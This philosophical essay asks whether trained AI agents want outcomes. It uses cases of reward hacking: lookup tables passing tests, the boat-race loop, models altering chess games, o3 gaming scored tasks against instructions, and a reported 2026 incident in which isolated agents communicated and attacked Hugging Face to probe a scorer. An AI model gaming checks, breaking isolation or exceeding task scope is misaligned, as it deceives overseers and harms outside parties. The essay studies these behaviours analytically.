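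The same reply would work for a network whose developers had paused training for the weekend, but not for a copy that a customer downloads, because the download doesn't include the tests or the training software. Nothing in the copy would turn a passed test into a learning signal. On a strict reading of the theory, the copy therefore has no intrinsic desires, even if it behaves exactly as the original did.

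Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends a view on which freezing makes no such difference. He writes about agency rather than desire, but he thinks that agents have goals and that having a goal requires a particular kind of history. He starts from Dretske's conditions for action. A system must have an internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment, and must learn to produce an output in that state partly because of this correlation. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets these conditions, but a thermostat doesn't because it has learned nothing.

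Butlin objects that an image classifier also meets these conditions. AlexNet, a 2012 system, learned to classify pictures from labelled examples. It developed internal states that correlated with pictures of pandas and caused it to answer "panda", but it doesn't pursue any goal. Butlin therefore also requires the learning process to be sensitive to what an output makes possible later.

For example, suppose the coding agent can submit a crude draft at once and earn 0.5. Or it can read the documentation, which earns nothing immediately but lets it earn 1 at the next step. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, passes credit back from later rewards to earlier actions. If it discounts a reward by 10% for each step of delay, the estimated value of reading the documentation moves towards

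0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

and the agent comes to prefer reading to submitting the draft. AlexNet's training couldn't produce behaviour like this, because it corrects each answer separately and takes no account of what comes next.

By this standard the toy coding agent isn't an agent. It makes a single choice for a single reward, which researchers call a bandit problem. Butlin says that systems that solve bandit problems are not generally agents, because they don't need to exploit how one output affects the next input. He also excludes language models that have only learned to predict the next word, such as GPT-3. Coding agents that learn by reinforcement over many steps are better candidates.

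Butlin holds that a frozen system can still be an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. But this makes agency depend on a system's history. Someone could use a record of the system's behaviour to train a second network, correcting it answer by answer until it did the same thing in every situation. Butlin accepts that the second network wouldn't be an agent. He says the same of a perfect replica of a human being that forms by chance in a swamp, at least at first. If we attribute goals to systems in order to predict what they will do, this distinction doesn't help, because both networks would respond to hidden tests in the same way.

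*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by the present ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. A frozen network could have this ability whatever its history, so the definition avoids the problem of identical networks with different pasts. However, it does not determine which of the modelled outcomes the network wants.

A language model with frozen parameters can still learn a pattern from examples in a conversation. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a belief must be open to revision in the light of evidence, which raises the worry that frozen models have no beliefs because they cannot revise anything. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that these models do make revisions within a conversation.

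A reward theorist could make a similar argument about desires. Suppose a frozen agent's representation of a failed test made the agent less likely to repeat the same approach for the rest of the session. If reward-based learning produced this change, the agent could have a desire that lasted as long as the session. But an agent might also change its approach because it had worked out a better plan, and on the reward theory that wouldn't be enough for a desire.

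### Wanting as seeing something good

Quinn's radio man sees nothing good about the radios being on. On evaluative theories, wanting something partly consists in seeing something good about it. In the simplest version, to desire p is to believe that p is good. This view is appealing because people often seem to do things just because they judge them good, as when someone goes to a school meeting because she thinks parents should.

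David Lewis argued that the simple version conflicts with standard decision theory. For example, let G be the claim that releasing a program would be good, and suppose the strength of a programmer's desire to release it always equals the probability she gives to G. Learning that the program will be released shouldn't by itself change how desirable the release is, so it shouldn't change the probability she gives to G. She must therefore treat G and the release as independent, and must continue to do so whatever she learns.

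Suppose she starts by treating G and the claim that the program is released as independent, each with a probability of 1/2. She then learns that at least one is true, which rules out the quarter of cases in which both are false. The probability of G rises to 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3. But among the remaining cases in which the program is released, G still holds in only half. The two are no longer independent, so her desire can't always equal her belief in G.

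Some philosophers have responded by reformulating the thesis. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie instead hold that to desire p is for p to *appear* good, in something like the way a face can look like Mikhail Gorbachev's. Someone can consistently say that a thing is good although it doesn't seem good to her, but Stampe thinks it would be inconsistent for her to say that she wants it although it doesn't seem good to her.

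T. M. Scanlon takes many motivating desires to be judgements about what one has reason to do. He also describes a "directed-attention" sense of desire, in which a person desires p when the thought of p keeps coming to mind in a favourable light and draws attention to considerations in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that desire affects other kinds of attention as well. For example, a football fan who wants her team to win notices people talking about the game even when nothing they say counts in favour of a win.

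Rats are a difficult case for all these theories. They want to get away from cats, but they probably have no concept or perception of goodness. If rats can want things without evaluating them, it's unclear why people should need to. An evaluative theorist could reply that rats only have urges, or that an appearance of goodness can be much simpler than the phrase suggests. On the second reply, more machines as well as more animals would count as wanting things.

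It isn't obvious what evaluation a trained network could be credited with. The reward is an evaluation in one sense, but the grader makes it. An agent that learns by Q-learning has its own estimates, which determine what it does, but an estimate that a lookup table will earn 1.0 is a forecast. A bookmaker can forecast that a horse will win without seeing anything good in its winning. The bookmaker doesn't try to make the horse win, whereas the agent always picks the action with the highest estimate, but this gives the agent only a disposition to act, which the radio man already has.

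Agents that plan come somewhat closer. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search through future possibilities can reasonably be said to act for reasons. A coding agent of this kind could read the test file because doing so leads to a high score. This gives it a reason to read the file, but doesn't show that it sees anything in favour of high scores. A radio man who planned could likewise have a reason to buy batteries without seeing anything in favour of turning on radios.

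Language models differ in that they produce sentences about what is good. Suppose a model writes that a lookup table would be cheating and that the user needs a real converter. It may only have learned to write what people write in such situations. The sentence would be better evidence of a judgement if the judgement changed for a relevant reason, such as learning that the user wanted a placeholder for a ten-date demonstration. The judgement should also affect the code. If the model writes the sentence and still delivers the lookup table, it might be like a person who believes that something is good but doesn't want it, or it might equally have made no judgement at all.

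Attention in Scanlon's sense is directed selectively by apparent reasons. In a language model, "attention" names the step in which the representation of each word takes in information from earlier words. This happens with every word the model processes, including words about outcomes that nobody would suppose it wants, so it doesn't show that the model wants an outcome.

### Wanting as the best explanation

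According to interpretationism, a view associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) judge such explanations by whether their predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and are easy to derive.

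Saying that a woman buys coffee because she wants some is useful because it also suggests that she won't want more after several cups and may want it again tomorrow. Physics would in principle predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is far less useful, because it gives no independent way of telling when the apple will want to.

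The view is appealing partly because people attributed desires to one another correctly long before they knew anything about brains. It also allows for aliens that act as people do but have quite different insides. But because it disregards the insides, it has trouble with cases in which they seem to matter. Lederman and Mahowald say that ELIZA, an early conversation program, had no beliefs or desires even if it fooled people, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation of a given length. Such a machine needn't make ELIZA's mistakes. Explaining it by beliefs and desires would be accurate and much easier than searching the table, so an interpretationist seems bound to say that it has them, though most people would say that it doesn't.

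Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists already have a case for attributing attitudes to language models. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may go on to say that Lu holds office hours and reads French. The model's training and parameters could explain these answers, but it's much easier to predict them by supposing that the model believes what it was told. If its answers about Lu contradicted one another often enough, that hypothesis would no longer explain much.

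Lederman and Mahowald also offer a more unusual argument, based on asking GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe them. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although no text in the training data used it for him. On a standard theory, introducing a new name requires an intention to refer to someone, so the example is some evidence that GPT-4 had such an intention. A sceptic can reply that the new name doesn't refer to anybody, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with that reply.

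Those examples come from an earlier generation of chatbots. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss coding agents, which divide a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. They think this behaviour is naturally described in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. But they don't consider the question settled, partly because the agents get their goals from users, start each session with no memory of the last one, and may have only shallow tendencies that change with the prompt.

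The least serious of these problems seems to be that the goals come from users. An employee can want to finish an assignment her manager gave her. *Interrogating artificial agency* similarly argues that artificial agents can act even if their agency is in some way parasitic on that of humans. Lack of memory isn't decisive either, since a person who forgot each day's work overnight could still want things during the day.

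Instability is harder to dismiss, and Goldstein and Levinstein call it potentially the most serious threat. If a small change in wording makes a model pursue a different outcome, no single desire explains its behaviour. They suggest that each session might produce a separate agent with its own desires, but accepting this means giving up on predicting one session from another. They also suggest that the model might have one stable goal behind its varied behaviour, such as pleasing the user. This explanation is useful only if we specify in advance what would please the user, since otherwise any behaviour would fit.

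The coding agent poses a similar problem within a single task. Suppose it has completed a thousand tasks on which writing working code was also the easiest way to pass the tests. "It wants the tests to pass" and "it wants working code" predict this record equally well, so the record is no evidence for one over the other. An interpretationist has to look at tasks on which the agent can achieve one outcome without the other, for example because a test contains a mistake and the agent must choose between passing it and getting the date right.

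Suppose the agent faces ten such tasks. An agent that wants the tests to pass would choose the pass 90% of the time, and one that wants working code would choose it 10% of the time. If the agent chooses the pass in eight tasks and the right date in two, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by

(0.9/0.1)⁸ × (0.1/0.9)² = 9⁶

or about 531,000 to 1. If it splits five and five, the ratio is 1 to 1 and both hypotheses have done badly, since each gave that split a probability of about 0.15%. The agent might then want different things in different circumstances, such as passes when the prompt mentions a score. It might also have no stable want that bears on the choice.

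Beliefs complicate this comparison, because one can always defend "it wants working code" by adding that the agent believed each mistaken test was correct. Davidson and Dennett's approach assigns beliefs and desires together, so it allows this in principle. But the added belief should also be evident in the agent's other behaviour. If the agent writes that the test is wrong and then satisfies it anyway, the defence needs another unusual belief, and the explanation soon becomes harder to use than its rival.

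If no actual or possible behaviour would favour one attribution over the other, an interpretationist should say there is no further fact about which outcome the agent wants. This raises little difficulty for the coding agent, because hidden tests and mistaken tests would easily separate the two outcomes.

### The three theories applied

The table compares these theories with the dispositional account. The careful programmer and the special-caser in the table were trained on the same visible tests. The careful programmer would correct its program if it learned of a fault, and the special-caser would write real code if the graders hid the tests. The frozen network is a downloaded copy of the special-caser, with fixed parameters and no training software.

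| Theory | Careful programmer | Special-caser | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dispositional** | Wants a working converter, if it would keep correcting faults that the tests miss. | Wants the tests to pass. | Wants the tests to pass, since its dispositions are the same. |
| **Reward-based** | Intrinsically wants the tests to pass, if its own representation of passing drove the learning. Wants working code only as a means. | Intrinsically wants the tests to pass, on the same condition. | Has no intrinsic desires, unless it still undergoes reward-based learning within a session. |
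| **Evaluative** | Wants a working converter only if it sees something good in one. Careful work doesn't establish this. | Wants the tests to pass only if it sees something good in passing. A high estimate of reward doesn't establish this. | Wants whatever it still sees as good. Fixed parameters don't rule this out. |
| **Interpretationist** | Wants a working converter, if this predicts its choices best when tests and working code come apart. | Wants the tests to pass, if this predicts its choices best in the same cases. | Wants the tests to pass, if its behaviour still fits that description. |

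## Meeting the specification without the intended outcome

The lookup table that passes all ten date tests is one example of specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues describe another, in which designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. The designers rewarded the agent for the height of the red brick's bottom face. Stacking was fairly difficult, so the agent earned the reward by turning the red brick upside down.

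The term "specification gaming" describes a mismatch between the specified outcome and the intended one, whatever the agent wants. Whether the term applies also depends on what the designers would have accepted. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised experts. The move counts as ingenuity rather than gaming because the designers wanted the program to win. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block and the Go move on one spectrum of unexpected solutions, and they know of no objective way to separate the good ones from the bad. An agent could have the same motive in both cases, so calling its behaviour gaming doesn't establish what it wants.

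### When a higher score can mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out formally when a measure can mislead. They compare a proxy reward, the one that training uses, with the true reward, which stands for what the designers want. A policy's value is the total reward it earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

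*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

where *J*₁ is a policy's value under the proxy and *J*₂ is its value under the true reward. In other words, the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic.

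| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The first policy scores higher on the proxy, but the owner would prefer the second, so this pair of rewards is hackable. If the owner rewards the robot for the attic and the bedroom, leaving out only the kitchen, the pair is no longer hackable, because no list of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

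But that holds only if the robot follows a fixed list. Suppose it can act at random, and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic or do nothing. On average it earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. The coin-tossing robot earns more from the proxy but is worth less to the owner, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair.

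Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When the set of policies includes every way of choosing at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is calculated by multiplying how often it takes each action in each situation by the reward for doing so, then adding up the results. Each reward function therefore has its own direction of improvement. If two directions differ, some small change in behaviour raises the policy's value under one reward function and lowers it under the other, as when the robot swaps the certainty of a kitchen for half a chance of an attic. The theorem applies to any set of policies with room for small changes in every direction. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because there is still room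 for such changes among them.

The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues argue that every true reward then has some unhackable proxy that differs from it and still distinguishes between policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem left out. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, and these points must not all lie on one line. The toy coding agent's two strategies break this condition, because two points always lie on a line. With only two programs to rank, any measure that isn't indifferent between them must either match the designers' ranking or reverse it, and the ten visible tests reverse it.

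Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is strict. A pair of policies can make a proxy hackable even if training would never find the worse one, or if the proxy merely overlooks some very good behaviour. A robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which is no cause for concern. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

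Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The definition considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the agent's behaviour before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

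A proxy can correlate very well with the intended outcome and still be hackable in this sense. Suppose the coding agent starts out writing broken programs half the time, careful programs 49% of the time and lookup tables 1% of the time. Broken programs pass no tests and convert no dates. The correlation between the test score and the share of untested dates that a program converts is then about 0.98, so a designer who checked the tests against the agent's early work would find them an excellent measure. On average, these early programs work on 44% of untested dates. But the policy that maximises the test score writes only lookup tables, which work on 5%.

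### The boat race

The best-known example of gaming comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained to play it. The designers wanted the boat to finish quickly, but the agent earned its reward by hitting green blocks along the route. It learned to circle, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

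Krakovna and colleagues explain the blocks as a shaping reward, which an agent gets for steps towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance. Shaping is safe if it is "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designers give every position on the course a number and reward the agent by the change in that number as it moves. A boat that goes in a circle ends where it began, so its rewards cancel out. A fixed reward for every block does not cancel out in this way.

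### Three readings of an agent that games

The boat's circling has three possible explanations. It might want points, as people who watch it tend to say. It might want to win the race and mistakenly believe that circling is how to do it. Or it might want neither, and circle because circling scored well during training. The same three explanations are possible for any agent that games its specification.

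They make different predictions about what happens when the agent learns something new. Suppose an experimenter tells the agent whether its shortcut will still score and whether the shortcut gives the user what they want, without changing the agent's parameters.

| What the agent learns about the shortcut | It wants the measure | It wants the intended outcome | It repeats what scored |
|---|---|---|---|
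| Still scores, but doesn't serve the user | Keeps using it | Drops it | Keeps using it |
| Serves the user, but no longer scores | Drops it | Keeps using it | Keeps using it |
| Neither scores nor serves the user | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps using it |

The first row identifies an agent that wanted the intended outcome but misjudged the means. The second distinguishes an agent that wants the score from one that is only repeating its past behaviour. The agent must believe what the experimenter tells it and be able to carry out some alternative. An agent can also want both outcomes and favour one when they conflict. Its choices should then depend on how much is at stake on each side.

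The boat responds only to the game, so nobody can tell it anything. The nearest equivalent would be to stop awarding points for the blocks and stop the training. If the screen looked the same, the boat's fixed policy would produce the same steering, and it would keep circling without earning points. Moving the blocks would be more informative. If the boat went after them in their new places, it would be pursuing something, but that would be the blocks rather than points. There is no good reason to think the boat has a false belief about how to win races.

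### Language models on small boards

Leike and colleagues built the AI Safety Gridworlds in 2017 to test whether agents behave safely in simple settings. Each gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves from cell to cell. On some boards, the agent earns an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures how well it does what the designers intended. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the boards into text and gave them to four language models. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 moves. The prompt included the board, the model's symbol and the possible moves, but didn't mention a goal or explain the rewards.

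One board is derived from the boat race. The agent earns observed reward by stepping onto arrow tiles around a circuit, and the hidden reward measures its progress around the circuit. In one episode, after step 36, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow, collected the reward and stepped back. It continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth.

| Model on the Boat Race board | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
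|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |

GPT-5-mini's loop earned less than half the observed reward that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by completing laps as the designers intended. Çağatan and Zhao call the loop an exploit, but it seems at least as likely that GPT-5-mini got stuck, since it had no stated goal and a record of only the last four steps.

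Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden reward rose by 31 points once its prompt included an instruction to complete laps, which suggests that not knowing the task was part of the problem. Çağatan and Zhao note that it still did worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no such instruction, and conclude that an unclear task isn't the main explanation. But the remaining gap could reflect a difference in skill between the two models. A fairer test of motive would be to give the looping model a clear goal and check whether it kept looping.

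A second board, Absent Supervisor, is more useful for separating the readings. A shortcut runs through a hazardous region, and taking it always lowers the hidden reward but lowers the observed reward only if a supervisor is present. An agent that pursued the observed reward and understood the board would take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, perhaps because nobody had told them what a supervisor was for. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in observed reward and 13.39 in hidden reward. This gap comes from how the board counts the penalty, though the totals alone could be mistaken for successful gaming.

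A third board tests whether an agent avoids a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a hidden reward of 41.27, about the highest possible, by making no attempt to avoid the tile. Its reasoning showed that it walked straight onto the tile because it mistook it for an object to collect. After the shutdown, it concluded that it must have picked the object up. It achieved the intended outcome through a misunderstanding, so a good hidden reward is no better evidence of motive than a bad one.

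Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the boards with reinforcement learning. The observed reward rose reliably, while the hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models settling on a strategy that scored early, before finding the safer route. That fits the third reading well, although a model disposed to pursue the observed reward could have stopped exploring for the same reason.

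### Chess and research tasks

In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act, to win at chess. Some altered the game instead of outplaying their opponent. Here the prompt did state a goal, and a model might have altered the game because it wanted the result to count as a win. It might also have repeated a way of getting around obstacles that had earned reward in training on other tasks. Or it might have wanted to do what the user asked and supposed that altering the game was allowed. This last explanation isn't far-fetched, since a person told only to beat a very strong program, and given free use of the computer, might think the task was a puzzle. Whether an altered game can count as a win is a separate question, which depends on what winning is.

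METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that frontier models were exploiting flaws in how its research and programming tasks were scored. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 whether such conduct matched the user's intentions, o3 answered that it did not. So o3 could tell the specified outcome from the intended one, at least when asked. This is evidence against the reading that o3 had misjudged the means, but it doesn't refute that reading, because the question may have prompted a thought that played no part in the original choice.

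An explicit instruction at the start is better evidence because the model has the relevant information before it acts. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* adapted the chess experiment and one of METR's research tasks, and tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. o3 gamed the tasks by far the most, often even when the prompt told it not to, followed by OpenAI's earlier o1-preview. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed them more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude Opus 4.

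Telling a model not to game the task is close to the first row of the table. An agent that wanted what the user wanted would usually stop. It might continue if it didn't realize the instruction covered what it was doing, but o3's answer to METR makes this less likely for o3. One weakness of the evidence is that another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the results using a single prompt. Still, the explanation that o3 meant well but misjudged the means looks like the weakest of the three.

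The instruction can't distinguish between the other two explanations, because an agent pursuing the score and an agent repeating behavior that scored well in training would both ignore it. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to tell the model that altered games will count as losses. If the model then plays ordinary chess or resigns, it was probably pursuing the recorded win. If it alters the game anyway, a habit from training is the better explanation. Experimenters have since run more careful tests of whether models adjust to what they believe a grader rewards.

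### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a very large number of agents. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) considers why they did it. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning.

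Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, which was a fault in the test. According to METR, they mostly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed, so they could get it to accept a solution that didn't meet the rules. METR classified the reasons given by 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions to their tasks or for records of other agents' attempts. METR notes that these two motives were hard to tell apart, since an agent could have looked for records to learn about the scoring.

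The agents' beliefs about the scorer are more revealing than the counts. The agents had already found a way to produce answers that would have earned full marks, but they held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had reached those answers. The instructions had said that agents would fail if they used any method other than the required one, and the agents had read a research paper that seemed to confirm this. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, yet the agents spent days trying to satisfy it. An agent that only repeated what had scored before might be expected to submit its answer as soon as it had one. These agents acted on their beliefs about what would earn a pass, which on the dispositional account is good evidence that they wanted one.

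It is hard to believe that the agents wanted the intended outcome and misjudged how to achieve it. They often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and METR found that this very rarely limited what they did. One agent reasoned that it should continue even though the attack was out of scope, because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

If the agents wanted high scores, it isn't clear whether they wanted them only for themselves or for other agents too. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to learn something useful to the others. Several of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances and had little to lose. One wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Another agent abandoned an experiment because the risk to its own task seemed greater than the benefit. We would expect both kinds of decision from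 agents that cared about their own scores. But many agents also shared discoveries that were no use to themselves, and 21 of the 100 gave helping their peers or the group as one of their reasons. They may have wanted other agents to pass as well. They may also have been doing what training had taught them, since one researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

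METR says it had so much material that it had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and that it had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that its analysis was misleading. METR had no access to the other model, which accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents. It also reports that the attacking agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped only to find something interesting. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

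That last gap matters for deciding whether the agents wanted a pass or acted out of habit. Training could have produced a general tendency to investigate graders, which would make an agent look for the scorer even when it had nothing to gain by finding it. Researchers could test this by credibly telling such agents that nobody will examine how they got their answers. Agents that wanted a pass should then submit the answers they already have without looking for the scorer, while agents with a habit of investigating graders should still look for it.

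## Telling a pursued outcome from a trained habit

The contractor in the payroll example tests every program carefully but wouldn't mind if the client threw it away. In ordinary conditions he does the same work as a programmer who cares whether the staff get paid, so watching them doesn't show which one cares. Psychologists had the same difficulty with rats that press levers for food, and in the 1980s they developed an experiment to deal with it.

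### Rats and spoiled food

A hungry rat that gets a food pellet for pressing a lever soon presses it often. It may press the lever because it expects a pellet and wants one. Or each pellet may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, in which case the rat needn't have food in mind. The second explanation comes from Edward Thorndike's law of effect. It works much like the toy update, which made a strategy more probable even though the agent represented nothing.

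Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested these explanations in 1981 by making the food unpleasant after the rats had learned to press. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the standard design:

1. The rat learns to press a lever for pellets.
2. The experimenter gives the rat pellets without any pressing, then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick. The rat comes to dislike the pellets.
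3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer produces anything.

A control group receives the same pellets and the same injections on separate days, so these rats have been just as ill but have no reason to associate the pellets with illness.

Withholding pellets in the last stage is essential. If pressing still produced them, the rat might press less because each press now led to something nasty, and the law of effect could explain that. To press less without pellets, the rat has to combine what it learned at two different times, first that pressing produces pellets and later that pellets are disgusting.

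After moderate training, rats press less than the controls, but after much longer training they often don't. Adams discovered this effect of overtraining, and according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a long series of later studies replicated it. Bouton notes that a rat in this condition would reject the pellet if offered one. The rat therefore still has the disposition that reliably produced food throughout training, even though it doesn't want the food.

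Dickinson and Bernard Balleine later set two criteria for calling an action goal-directed. The animal must perform it because it knows that the action brings about the outcome, and because it currently values that outcome. Spoiling the food tests only the second criterion. To test the first, an experimenter could deliver pellets at the same rate whether or not the rat pressed. A rat that understood this would have no reason to keep pressing. Together the criteria come close to the dispositional account of wanting.

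The amount of training is a poor guide to whether an action has become a habit. In one experiment from Bouton's laboratory, rats could earn pellets by pressing a lever only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less once the food had made them ill, so pressing had not become a habit. Rats in simpler set-ups can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. The researchers then compared two groups with the same number of rewarded presses. Rats that could earn a pellet during every tone formed a habit, while rats that could earn one during only half the tones did not. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing when they can predict the result.

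Other results are mixed. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that many studies have found no habit even after extensive training, including a classic one in which rats learned two actions for two different foods. But in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, Bar Or and Klavir (2021) did find habits in mice trained extensively with two levers and two rewards.

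Habits are also less permanent than they seem. Bouton reviews evidence that an unexpected reward or a move to a new place can make an overtrained animal sensitive to the value of the food again. He concludes that habit learning inhibits goal-directed behaviour without erasing it. The habit masks the rat's disposition to act on what it values, in the sense used earlier for fragile glasses. Similarly, a driver who sets off for the market on Saturday and finds himself on the road to his office still wants to get to the market, but habit is temporarily controlling where he drives. The experiment therefore shows what is producing a particular behaviour, but not everything the animal wants.

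### When unchanged behaviour misleads

A rat can keep pressing a lever without acting out of habit. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes a study in which Dickinson and Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, with both devices disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although one would expect thirsty rats to prefer the lever.

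These rats seem to have been ignorant rather than inflexible, even though their behavior looks like habit. They had never found out that sugar water is especially good when one is thirsty. A second group had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the training began, and those rats pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain.

In a related experiment, rats that had trained while hungry pressed the lever just as often when they were full, but didn't go on to open the flap that covered the food. The two actions had always been parts of one sequence, yet only the second adjusted to the lack of hunger. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* suggests that this is because opening the flap is much closer in time to eating. Whatever the reason, it would be a mistake to classify the whole sequence as either goal-directed or habitual.

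The experimenter can also fail to make the outcome sufficiently unattractive. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that such inadequate devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. A volunteer who still finds a supposedly worthless prize a little attractive has a reason to keep working for it.

Good designs check for a general loss of appetite. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse took the test twice, once after 45 minutes of free access to the flavoured drink it had worked for and once after 45 minutes with a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after the other flavour. A general loss of appetite can't explain that difference, because the researchers confirmed that the mice had drunk similar amounts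 both times.

### Turner on what reward does

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made a point about trained agents that resembles Thorndike's explanation of the rats. Many people assumed that an agent trained by reinforcement learning would try to get as much reward as possible. Turner's argument against this assumption runs roughly as follows:

1. Reward strengthens whatever internal processes led to the rewarded behaviour.
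2. Those processes need not represent reward.
3. So training an agent with reward doesn't guarantee that the agent aims at reward.

Rewarding a robot for picking up litter might strengthen its tendencies to recognise litter, approach it and put it in a bin. The robot might then seek out litter without thinking about the reward. Turner concluded that designers should treat reward as a tool for shaping an agent, not as a statement of what they value. People who reward a dog for standing on its hind legs usually do so to help it learn the trick, not because they value raised paws.

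Turner also predicted that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning would not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. This bolder claim doesn't follow from the three steps, which don't determine what any particular agent will aim at.

Some critics object that the argument applies only to methods that adjust behaviour directly, such as policy gradient. An agent that predicts the reward from each plan and carries out the one with the highest prediction does aim at reward, because its designers built it to. Turner's defenders accept this but say he was writing about the direct methods. The critics reply that a direct method can train a network that does something like planning internally.

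A simple gambling task illustrates the reply. One lever pays out 60% of the time and another pays out 20% of the time, and occasionally the experimenters swap them. Suppose an agent that has been pulling the better lever puts the odds that a swap has just happened at 1 to 20. A failure has a 40% chance on the good lever and an 80% chance on the bad one, so each failure in a row doubles those odds. After *n* failures they are

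odds of a swap = 2ⁿ ÷ 20

which is 0.8 after four failures and 1.6 after five. The agent should therefore change levers after the fifth. Policy gradient could train a network with a memory to do exactly this, although the algorithm itself knows nothing about levers or swaps. The network would then be following the payouts and going wherever it expected more of them.

But the network might only have learned a fixed rule to switch levers after five failures. One could test this by telling it that the levers now pay out 90% and 10% of the time. Each failure would then multiply the odds that it was on the worse lever by 9, so an agent working out where to find payouts would switch after two failures, while an agent with the fixed rule would still wait for five.

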